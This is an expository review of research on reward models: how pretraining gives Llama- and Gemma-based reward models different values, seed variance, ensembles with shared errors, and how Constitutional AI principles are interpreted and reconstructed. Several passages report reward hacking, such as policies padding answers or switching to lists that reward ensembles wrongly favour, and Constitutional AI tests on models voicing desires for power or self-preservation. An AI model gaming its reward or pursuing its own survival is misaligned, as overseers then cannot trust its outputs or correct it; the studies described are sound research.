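More pretraining can change which concept a model learns from the same labels. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports 3,471 fine-tuning experiments on 13 versions of the language model RoBERTa. In some tasks, a grammatical feature and a superficial one, such as the presence of a particular word, predicted the labels equally well. The models learned to represent both kinds of feature with relatively little pretraining, but began to prefer the grammatical ones only after more than a billion words. This preference strengthened with further pretraining, though it varied considerably between pairs of features.

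Inductive bias can also spread what a reward model learns far beyond its data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain inverted its preferences in seven other domains. The pairs fit a narrow rule that favoured harm in one domain equally well, but the model learned a much broader one. Narrow fine-tuning of any kind brought the network's representations of sound and harmful responses closer together, and harmful data then moved the harmful ones to the side that the output layer scores positively. The inversion probably spread because the network already represented harm in similar ways across domains, so a general reversal took less change than making an exception for one domain. The result also shows that a reward model's existing preferences are not necessarily hard to overturn.

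### Exhaustive token search

Christian and colleagues studied what reward models favour where nobody has collected labels. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer, then examined the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens, a method they call exhaustive token search. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. Because the search covers all of them, the result doesn't depend on which answers a researcher thought to try.

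Of ten reward models studied in 2025, four were based on Gemma 2 and six on a version of Llama 3. They ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine were in the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard. Two came from the same developer, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. As answers for the "greatest thing ever", the Gemma model ranked forms of "love" highest, along with "wonder" and "hope", while the Llama model ranked "freedom", "opportunity" and "discovery" highest. The lowest-ranked answers were words for violence, slurs and profanities for the Gemma model, and mostly fragments of code for the Llama model.

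A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reports that these two models were trained on the same preference data, so different labels can't explain the contrast. It also reports that the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in token-rank differences among the ten models.

That percentage doesn't isolate the effect of the base model. In the original study, base model, developer, size and leaderboard position each predicted how similar two models' rankings were. When the researchers put all four into one regression, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the base model's contribution was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance (p < 0.10). A stepwise analysis kept both leaderboard position and base model, but the base model's coefficient was much smaller (0.05 compared with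 0.69). The three highest-ranked models were all 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, which makes the factors hard to separate in a sample of ten. The controlled training runs in the follow-up are much better evidence of the base model's effect.

### Framing, frequency and identity groups

The score for a single word depends on how well the word suits the question, not just on how positive it is. Positive words scored higher as answers to a question about "the greatest thing ever", and the models distinguished among them more finely than among negative words. When the question was about "the worst thing ever", negative words scored higher. The second ranking was not the reverse of the first, because many tokens scored badly on both questions and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. The score therefore has at least one component besides good and bad.

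Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, partly because positive words are more common in English. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis controlling for sentiment. The table shows in how many of the ten models frequency had a statistically significant positive effect.

| Question | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
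| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment thus explains most of the effect for "best" and none of it for "worst". Christian and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from pretraining, which teaches a model how common words are. Annotators might also prefer familiar words, but they are unlikely to have compared one-word answers to questions like these.

The reward models gave very low scores to the names of some identity groups. The researchers compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website whose users choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Its users ranked "Black people" about 200th of some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average.

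A penalty for mentioning these groups at all fits the evidence better than contempt for them does. A search for short answers that the small Gemma model scores low found "Jews" for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. If the low scores reflected contempt, "Jews" should have scored high as an answer to the "worst" question.

Christian and colleagues think such a penalty probably comes from training for harmlessness, because identity groups appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected responses. They also suggest that a model might hedge against words that are offensive only in some contexts, since a one-word answer provides no context. To separate these two explanations, a developer could train on data in which good responses mention these groups as often as bad ones do. Pretraining is another possible source, but evidence from the Gemma language models counts against it.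 When the researchers added each token's log-probabilities as an answer to the "best" and "worst" questions, taboo words did not cluster at the bottom, whereas in the reward models they had. The comparison with the website's users may also misstate the gap, because those users are not a representative sample.

### Agency in Llama, communion in Gemma

In the follow-up study, Christian and colleagues replaced the informal contrast between "freedom" and "love" with two dimensions from psychology. Agency concerns individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion concerns relationships with others (love, family, friendship). They had ten leading reward models rank words from validated lists for each dimension as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

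When the question was about the best thing, models based on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models based on Gemma did. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary that the two families share, the Gemma models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Both families therefore favoured communion over agency, but the Llama models did so less strongly.

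Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. A model that scored communion words highly whatever the question would not show this reversal. A second set of word lists, covering five moral foundations, gave less clear results. Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed with the question. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect the models' response to the words themselves rather than to what the words describe.

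If these differences come from pretraining, the language models should show them before any preference training. The researchers compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave 82 nouns from the lists. For the positive questions, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for the negative questions. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. The comparison doesn't show which part of pretraining is responsible, since the two model families differ in more than their data.

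The researchers then compared the language models over their whole shared vocabulary. The implicit reward used in DPO compares a model's probabilities after training with those before it. The same calculation works for any two models, so one can treat Llama as if someone had produced it by training Gemma, and ask which reward would have caused the change. The raw difference in log-probability is a poor guide, because it can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore weighted it:

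score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If a junk token goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the raw difference is 6.9 but the weighted score is about 0.000000003. A token that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.44. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and all ten ranked at the top of the list.

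In a comparison of Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B on the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked first of 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally widened as the models got larger. At least in these families, scale alone doesn't appear to make base models converge on the same values.

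### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings, so that only the base model differed. In one experiment they used the Skywork dataset of about 77,000 pairs and tested the models after every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two models on agency and communion was widest at the start, shrank over the first four checkpoints, and then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training.

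The two models had moved towards each other. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "decision" and "accuracy". If the preference pairs had been orthogonal to the difference, as in the case that *LEVI* describes, the gap should not have narrowed. The data apparently contained some relevant contrasts, but too few to override the starting point.

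In further runs, the researchers varied the source and quantity of the data, using subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The source made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it.

That number doesn't carry over to other base models. In an exploratory test, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma's. The gap between it and both other models did not narrow during training on the Skywork data and may have grown, and it was still present after more than 100,000 pairs.

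A large gap also remained between the Llama and Gemma versions of the Generalizable Reward Model after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. This design keeps the base model's output layer for text and adds a penalty that preserves its ability to generate text. The penalty may protect the base model's values along with its other knowledge. But these models differ from the researchers' own in data as well as method, so the comparison can't show that the penalty is why the gap remained.

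The same pattern appears in language models trained on preferences. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a psychological model of polite speech to estimate how language models weigh competing values. Values shifted most early in training, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback dataset or training method. If a developer builds the policy and the reward model from the same base, that base's leanings enter both through the reward and through the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting model.

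### Do one-word answers matter?

People rarely ask an assistant to name the greatest thing ever, and developers use reward models to score whole paragraphs, so a preference for "freedom" over "love" might have no effect on ordinary responses. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that relying on short answers limits which questions they can study.

They reply first that the result held across 54 prompts, up from three in the earlier study. This rules out a quirk of one phrasing, but the prompts are all close variants of the same question, such as "What is the best thing of all time? Please answer in one word only." Their second reply concerns longer answers. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm designed for jailbreaks, which repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. For "What is the best thing ever?", it produced strings full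 of praise for love and answers saying that the question is subjective. Strings of code scored worst. The search used the small Gemma model, whose lowest-scoring single tokens had mostly been slurs and words for violence.

In this model, then, the best answers stay similar when they are longer, but the worst ones don't. The optimised strings are also often ungrammatical, which makes them even less like normal responses than single words are. A more relevant test would compare, for example, two good answers to a request for career advice, one emphasising independence and the other family. The studies establish that reward models inherit different values from their base models on a question where those values are easy to see, but the size of the effect on everyday responses is still unclear.

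### Differences between seeds

Developers can investigate why base models differ, but reward models can also differ when only the random seed changes, the number that determines all the random choices in a training run. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each of three tasks, the researchers then fine-tuned five reward models from each copy, each with a different seed, which gave 25 reward models per size.

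On familiar data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, they predicted preferences between assistant responses with an average accuracy of 69.2% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points. They disagreed more on new responses. The researchers had one reward model pick the best of several responses from a language model, then had the others score its pick. Models from the same pretrained copy scored the pick somewhat lower than the model that chose it, and models from other copies scored it much lower. When two models from different copies each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, particularly with a weak KL penalty, because it moved the policy's responses further from the familiar data.

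Some of this variation comes from the output layer alone. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) first trained one reward model based on Gemma 2B. They then froze everything except the output layer, added nine more output layers, and trained all ten on the same set of about 50,000 pairs. For a typical good response in RewardBench, the ten scores had a variance of nearly 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points.

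That variance alone could be harmless, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also measured the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, which such a constant doesn't affect, and found that it varied substantially too. If it varied as much as the scores did, a typical difference of 2 points could easily be 0 in one model and 4 in another. The first model would then give the preferred response a 0.50 probability of winning, and the second would give it 0.98.

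All ten output layers take the same hidden vectors as input, so they can differ only in how they weight the same features. Some of the difference may be left over from their random starting weights, in directions that the training pairs didn't cover. The original output layer had also trained for longer than the other nine. The experiment measures how much the data leave undetermined once the features are fixed, and gives little evidence of how much fully separate training runs would differ.

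*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) suggests that the variation between seeds depends heavily on the kind of question. The researchers trained a reward model with five different seeds and tested it on RewardBench 2. The reported variation was about 0.011 for the overall score but 0.072 for Ties, the part with several equally good answers per question, so an average accuracy can hide this kind of instability. When they repeated the training five times with one seed, the variation on Ties fell to 0.008, which means the seed was responsible for most of it.

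Chance can also create high scores where the data don't reach. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for an agent that should stay in one of two rooms. The agent that supplied the training data spent nearly all its time in the correct room, so the data included little from the other room, and single networks sometimes gave that room spuriously high rewards. When the researchers froze such a reward and trained a new agent on it, the new agent sometimes earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks reduced the spurious rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original.

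### What ensembles can and can't correct

Such a group of reward models is called an ensemble. A developer can combine its members' scores by taking their average, their median or a more cautious statistic, but the median of five scores is meaningless if each model has added a different constant. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this with a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

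The researchers had reward models choose the best of several candidate summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the choices with ordinary summaries. The summaries chosen by single models won 85.3% of the time on average, those chosen by ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds won 87.3%, and those chosen by ensembles with different pretraining seeds won 90%. Separately pretrained models varied more, which made them more useful together. All of these win rates may be too high, because the larger reward model had learned from the same preference data. When the researchers used a different language model as the judge, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the policy worse.

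Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds failed when all the members had the same error. In one experiment, a policy trained to be helpful began to write about half of its answers as lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data, so the labels gave no simple reason to favour them. Yet the ensemble rewarded lists, as did several members individually. Perhaps lists resembled something else that annotators liked, such as clear organisation. In other experiments, summaries doubled in length or left out most of their numbers, and the members again scored these changes as improvements.

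The arithmetic explains why nobody can detect such errors by looking for disagreement. Suppose each model's score is the true value, plus an error b that all the models share, plus an error of its own:

rᵢ = true value + b + eᵢ

Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels b and leaves only eᵢ − eⱼ. If a padded answer deserves a score of 1 and five models give it 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, they agree almost perfectly, but all are about 2 points too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement is most informative about the separate errors, which averaging already suppresses.

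If reward models with the same training data and base model give a response different scores, the data and the base model together don't determine its score, and any interpretation that predicts one score for it can't be true of all the models. If the reward models agree, the data may have determined the score, or their shared base model may have led them to the same score. Agreement among reward models that share a base model and differ only in their fine-tuning seed is therefore poor evidence that the data determined the score.

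Using models from different companies does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models' errors are more alike when the models share a developer or base architecture, and also when both models are accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that leading judge models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench, slightly above the 0.40 among judges from Google's Gemini family. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, which could be similar training text, similar methods, or mistakes in the benchmark's labels.

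A correlation of this size greatly reduces the value of a panel. If k judges have equally variable errors with correlation ρ, they are worth as much as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ at 0.42, ten judges are worth about 2.1 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.4.

Agreement between reward models is stronger evidence that the preference data shaped them when their pretrained models disagreed. Llama and Gemma favoured different words before preference training, so if reward models built on them rank those words alike after 100,000 pairs, the preference data probably caused the agreement. But both reward models learned from the same labels, so if annotators consistently chose confident false answers over hesitant true ones, both could favour false answers.

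## How much a written principle settles

Preference labels record what people chose but not why. A developer who wants a reward model to track accuracy, rather than whatever annotators mistook for it, can write "choose the more accurate response" and have a judge model produce the labels. The labels are then based on an explicit statement of the intended concept, but the judge still has to apply that statement to each pair, and the reward model learns only from the labels.

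### From a principle to a score

The best-known method of this kind is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe its two phases. First, a language model criticises and revises its own responses in light of randomly chosen principles, and the developers train a model on the revisions. Then a judge model compares pairs of responses, and its verdicts become the training signal for reinforcement learning. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, break the comparison phase into five steps:

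1. Developers collect questions that might elicit some unwanted behaviour, such as expressing a desire for power.
2. A language model writes two responses to each question.
3. A judge model receives the question, the two responses and one principle, in the form of a multiple-choice question. The developers record the probabilities it gives to the answers A and B.
4. The developers train a reward model on these probabilities.
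5. They train a policy on the reward model's scores.

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, with the rest going to other tokens, the target for A is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The loss is lowest when the reward model predicts exactly that, which requires

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = log(p_A / p_B)

In this example the gap is log 3, about 1.1 points. Training therefore pushes the gap between scores towards the judge's log-odds, so the scores depend on the judge's confidence as well as on which response it favours. Developers sometimes override that confidence. Kundu and colleagues kept the probabilities between 40% and 60% for a comparison model trained with more conventional principles about harm, because this had worked better in earlier research. The target gap for a harmlessness comparison therefore could not exceed 0.41 points, however clear the case.

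Interpretation happens mainly at the third step. The judge in these experiments was a pretrained model with no further training, so it had to interpret each principle using what it had learned from ordinary text. Its prompt also contained worked examples of the labelling task, which are not in the constitution but could affect how it applied a principle. The developers drew one principle at random for each comparison, so when principles conflicted, chance determined which one applied. The reward model then generalises from the labels, and whatever preference pairs leave undetermined is also undetermined here.

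### "Good for humanity"

Kundu and colleagues tested how general a principle can be. They began with principles aimed at five specific traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and trained a reward model on the judge's labels. They then wrote nine principles that name none of these traits. One has the judge choose the response that is "less existentially risky for the human race", and another the response that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. For one of the reward models trained with the new principles, they reused the same questions and responses, so only the principles and the resulting labels changed.

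The general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones on several of nine test sets, which checked whether the reward model preferred a harmless answer to one that expressed an unwanted trait. They did worst on an AI's claims to an identity of its own, where the reward models preferred the answer that the researchers considered harmless only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. If so, the low figure may not reflect a mistake, because a judge could fully understand the principle and still see no threat to humanity in such a claim.

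The size of the reward model also mattered. All the reward models learned from labels by the same judge, but the general principles were effective against the nine traits only in the largest, 175-billion-parameter model. Smaller models still learned to recognise ordinary harmful content fairly well, so they seem to have learned a narrower concept from the same labels than the largest model did.

Policies trained on these scores show how much the phrase "good for humanity" leaves open. The researchers asked what the AI would do to stop others from taking something essential to its survival. A policy trained only on the "good for humanity" reward declined to discuss it and recommended consulting human experts. Another policy, whose reward model had also learned from people's judgments of helpfulness, answered that it would not deceive or harm anyone to survive. Either response could be best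 for humanity, depending on whether one worries more about an AI's opinions or its refusal to answer.

Kundu and colleagues, quoted in Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), acknowledge that their approach leaves interpretation to the AI system. They expect that interpretation to be "culture-bound" and presume that the pretraining data determine it in some complex way. Judges built on different base models may then apply the same principle differently, just as reward models built on Llama and Gemma had different leanings before anyone collected a label.

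### Vague and conflicting principles

The constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 combined very different kinds of principles, from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, without ranking them. Caputo compares them to ordinary statutes with no higher law to settle conflicts between them. He and his colleagues point out that being as helpful as possible often conflicts with safety, and that reducing long-run risks to humanity can conflict with respecting a person's independence.

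Principles written with public input can still be vague or contradictory. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them. The developers filtered out many of the contradictory statements, but He and colleagues still found conflicts in the final list, along with principles as vague as choosing the "most acceptable" response. Legislatures often leave a record of debates that can help a court decide what a vague phrase was for, but a judge model receives no such record.

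To measure how often a list of principles determines a label, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, took 21 principles from that public project. They had GPT-4o apply each one separately to response pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, with the option of no preference. They distinguish three outcomes:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
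- Conflict: two principles favour different responses.
- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

Only consensus determines the label. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs, and the rest showed consensus or indifference.

Even where there was consensus, the human annotators had chosen the other response 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Reward models fine-tuned on these labels disagreed with the consensus nearly as often (about 22% and 13%). The annotators had not worked from this list of principles, so they may have had good reasons that it omits, or GPT-4o may have misapplied the principles. When GPT-4o itself chose between the responses, it disagreed with the consensus less than 1% of the time, but the consensus consisted of its own verdicts, so this figure measures only its consistency. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the consensus 9.3%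 of the time in one dataset and 6.9% in the other.

Where principles conflict, Buyl and colleagues estimate the annotators' priorities by giving each principle c a weight w:

P(annotator sides with c over c′) = σ(w_c − w_c′)

This applies the Bradley–Terry formula to principles instead of responses. It can show, for example, that annotators usually put helpfulness above caution even if no written rule does. But one weight per principle cannot represent annotators who put caution first only for medical questions.

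*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, to argue that even with more principles, someone must still decide which of them apply and which take precedence. Nobody can recover that decision from a binary label, so a dataset may appear to follow a constitution even if annotators' tie-breaking produced many of the labels. Razeghi also warns against auditing a constitution only on fixed pairs of responses. In an unclear case, a deployed model may ask the user a question, refuse, or give a tentative answer, and comparing two ready-made responses doesn't show how often it would do each.

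### One rule, several judges

He and colleagues gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and put it in charge of an imaginary lift during a lockdown for a deadly virus. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. When a couple who seemed unaware of the outbreak asked for the lobby, the model locked them in to keep them safe. It later released them on the grounds that further confinement might do more harm than good. A model that counted confinement as an injury from the start would have opened the doors at once.

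The researchers turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules of the form "Your response must …". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was above 85% for two of these rules, one about equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit.

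Unanimity among five judges is a demanding standard. If each judge independently gave an unusual verdict 13% of the time, they would disagree in half of all conversations. For them to disagree in 85% of conversations, each would have to give an unusual verdict about 32% of the time, which is too often to dismiss as an occasional slip.

Some of the disagreement comes from how narrowly or broadly the judges read a rule. The researchers told each judge to interpret a rule narrowly, by its literal text, and then broadly, by its apparent purpose. They selected the conversations in which the two instructions produced opposite verdicts and checked which verdict the judge gave with no instruction. All five models leaned towards the broad interpretation overall, but to different degrees, and the results also varied by rule. The models nearly always favoured the broad interpretation of a rule about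 minimising existential risks, but most leaned towards the narrow interpretation of a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge reads every rule equally broadly and apply a single correction.

### Prescribing an interpretation and rewriting the rule

Courts reduce this kind of disagreement partly through canons of construction, which are conventions for reading legal texts. He et al. wrote 12 instructions modelled on such conventions and gave all five judges the same one each time. They tested the instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For every rule, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when given no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the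 rule about desiring only humanity's benefit.

A legislature or agency can also clarify the text. To imitate this, the researchers had one judge model apply a rule under each of the 12 instructions, which gave them 12 simulated interpreters. They measured disagreement by entropy:

D = −Σ P(v) log₂ P(v)

where P(v) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict v. With two possible verdicts, D is 0 if all 12 agree, 0.41 if one dissents, and 1 if they split evenly. A small language model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that lowered the average entropy. In one version, they trained this model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that also penalised large changes to the text.

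The table shows the best rewording of each of five other high-disagreement rules, with the average entropy on 5,000 conversations that the researchers had not used to revise the rules.

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and related rights | Do not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
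| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

For the rule about threats to humanity, the drop is like going from one dissenter in every conversation to one in about 8% of conversations. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in these revisions.

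Three of the revisions nevertheless turn a duty to do something into a duty not to do something. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with torture, so it is unclear whether a response such as a pancake recipe complies with the original rule to oppose it. The recipe clearly complies with a rule against promoting torture. This added clarity probably explains much of the improvement. The change also means that a response that describes slavery without comment could fail the old rule and pass the new one.

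Low entropy is not enough to make a rule useful for training. The interpreters might agree because nearly every response complies or nearly none does, and such a rule would rarely help a judge choose between two ordinary responses. He et al. also caution that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended. And since the 12 interpreters were one model given 12 instructions, their agreement does not show that different models would agree.

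### Extracting principles from preferences

Constitutional AI goes from principles to labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction and look for a short list of principles from which a language model can reproduce existing labels. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model sees a pair of responses and the label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
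2. An algorithm groups principles with similar wording.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The researchers drop principles that rarely apply or do more harm than good, and keep those with the largest surplus of correct over incorrect votes.

The researchers test the list of principles, or constitution, by giving it to a judge model and counting how many labels the model reproduces on new pairs. A high count can be misleading. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons with labels from four annotators each, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one, because its preferences already resembled the annotators'. A better test reverses the labels, so that they contradict the model's preferences. The researchers extracted principles from half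 of the reversed data and tested them on the other half. Agreement with the reversed labels rose from 34% without a constitution to 61% with one, so the principles influenced the judge but did not fully overcome its preferences. In a smaller version of the test, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions that had helped GPT-4o.

The method can reveal habits that annotators might not admit to. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of choosing a response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to about 97% of pairs in both Chatbot Arena, a collection of website users' votes, and PRISM, and it matched about 57% of the choices in each. Hardly anyone would choose a response because it is too long. The researchers stress that their principles correlate with the labels but may not be the annotators' reasons, and that several constitutions may explain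 the same data equally well.

### The discoverer, the annotator and the executor

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) investigate why a list of principles isn't a decision rule. They separate three roles that a single language model often performs. The *discoverer* proposes principles from labelled pairs. The *annotator* applies each principle to each pair and votes A, B or "not applicable". The *executor* produces a final label from the votes or from the text of the principles.

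An invented case shows why the executor matters. A user asks whether cooked rice that stood out overnight is safe to eat. Response A is a curt warning that bacteria may have grown in it and that reheating may not make it safe. Response B is friendly, gives detailed reheating instructions, and says the rice will be fine. The constitution has three principles:

| Principle | Vote | How often it matches annotators' choices |
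|---|---|---|
| Choose the more accurate response | A | 70% |
| Choose the response with more practical detail | B | 60% |
| Choose the friendlier response | B | 60% |

A majority vote of the principles selects B, by two to one. A priority rule, which follows the applicable principle with the best record, selects A. Drawing one principle at random, as in constitutional training, selects B two thirds of the time. A reward model trained on many such draws would score B higher than A by log 2, or about 0.7 points.

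Another option is to weight each vote by its reliability. If the votes are independent evidence of what annotators would choose, the correct weight for each is the log-odds that it matches their choice. Accuracy's weight is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and the other two weights add up to 2 × log(0.6/0.4), about 0.81, so A wins narrowly. If accuracy matched 69% of choices instead of 70%, its weight would fall to 0.80 and B would win, without any change to the wording of the constitution.

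This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that written principles will remove underdetermination. Every executor gives the same label when the accurate response is also the detailed and friendly one. But as with accuracy and length, the informative pairs are those in which one response is more accurate and the other is more detailed and friendly, and the label for those pairs depends on the executor. A majority vote would train the reward model to favour detail and friendliness over accuracy, while the priority rule would train it to favour accuracy.

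### How much the executor changes

Clifford and colleagues ran this procedure on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat. For each of the 18 combinations of dataset and model, they selected 30 principles and compared five executors on held-out pairs. One executor was a language model that read the constitution and chose a response, as judge models usually do. The other four used only the annotator's votes. They were a majority vote, a priority rule, a decision tree, and LightGBM, which combines many small trees.

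They repeated the experiment with better principles. Their refinement procedure, ICAI+, tries each candidate on a small sample of training pairs and discards those that rarely apply or often mislead. It then shows the discoverer examples where the mediocre principles succeeded and failed, and has it rewrite them. The original method produced principles such as preferring "more specific hashtags". The refined ones tend to be broader and contain exceptions, such as favouring complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy".

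| Executor | Matches human label, original | Matches human label, refined | Agrees with language-model judge, original | Agrees with language-model judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority rule | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

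With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote gave different labels to more than a quarter of the pairs. Refining the principles reduced this to about a fifth and nearly eliminated the judge's advantage in matching human labels. Clifford and colleagues infer that the judge had been using its own preferences to compensate for vague or narrow principles. This fits Findeis and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o could match AlpacaEval's annotators without any constitution.

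Even a transparent executor, such as a decision tree, has its own bias. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves (the ends of its branches) to reproduce a majority vote over an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles that is 16,384 leaves, while a priority rule needs only 59. Researchers keep trees small to make them readable and to avoid fitting noise, and small trees favour rules that resemble a priority order. After refinement, the decision tree agreed with the priority rule on 95.5% of pairs. A researcher who examined only the tree might conclude that annotators rank their principles, even though keeping the tree small had made that result likely.

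### When models disagree about a single principle

The annotator's votes are also uncertain. Clifford and colleagues took principles from all six models and had every model apply them. Two different models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both marked it as applicable, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Repeated runs of the same model agreed 87.0% of the time on whether the principle applied and 80.5% on the response.

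Different models therefore gave different verdicts in 27.8% of cases, and repeated runs of a single model did so in 19.5%. The difference of about 8 points measures the lasting disagreement between models, by the same reasoning that separates annotators who consistently disagree from those who waver. The larger part of the disagreement is inconsistency within each model. Averaging several runs of one judge would reduce this inconsistency, but not the lasting differences between models.

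Weaker models also lower the average. Agreement between models on the verdict rises to about 75% without GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six. DeepSeek and GPT-4o agreed with each other 79.9% of the time, almost as often as a typical model agrees with itself. Stronger models were available by late 2026 and may well agree more, though models that agree can still share the same errors.

The constitution depends on which model writes it. DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini each wrote a constitution for PRISM and then judged held-out examples with it, reconstructing 65.7% and 66.0% of the labels. DeepSeek's constitution emphasised relationships, staying in character, and understanding the user's concerns. GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to elaborate, avoiding repetition, and giving advice on managing cash flow. Clifford and colleagues conclude that success at reconstructing labels does not single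 out one explanation of them.

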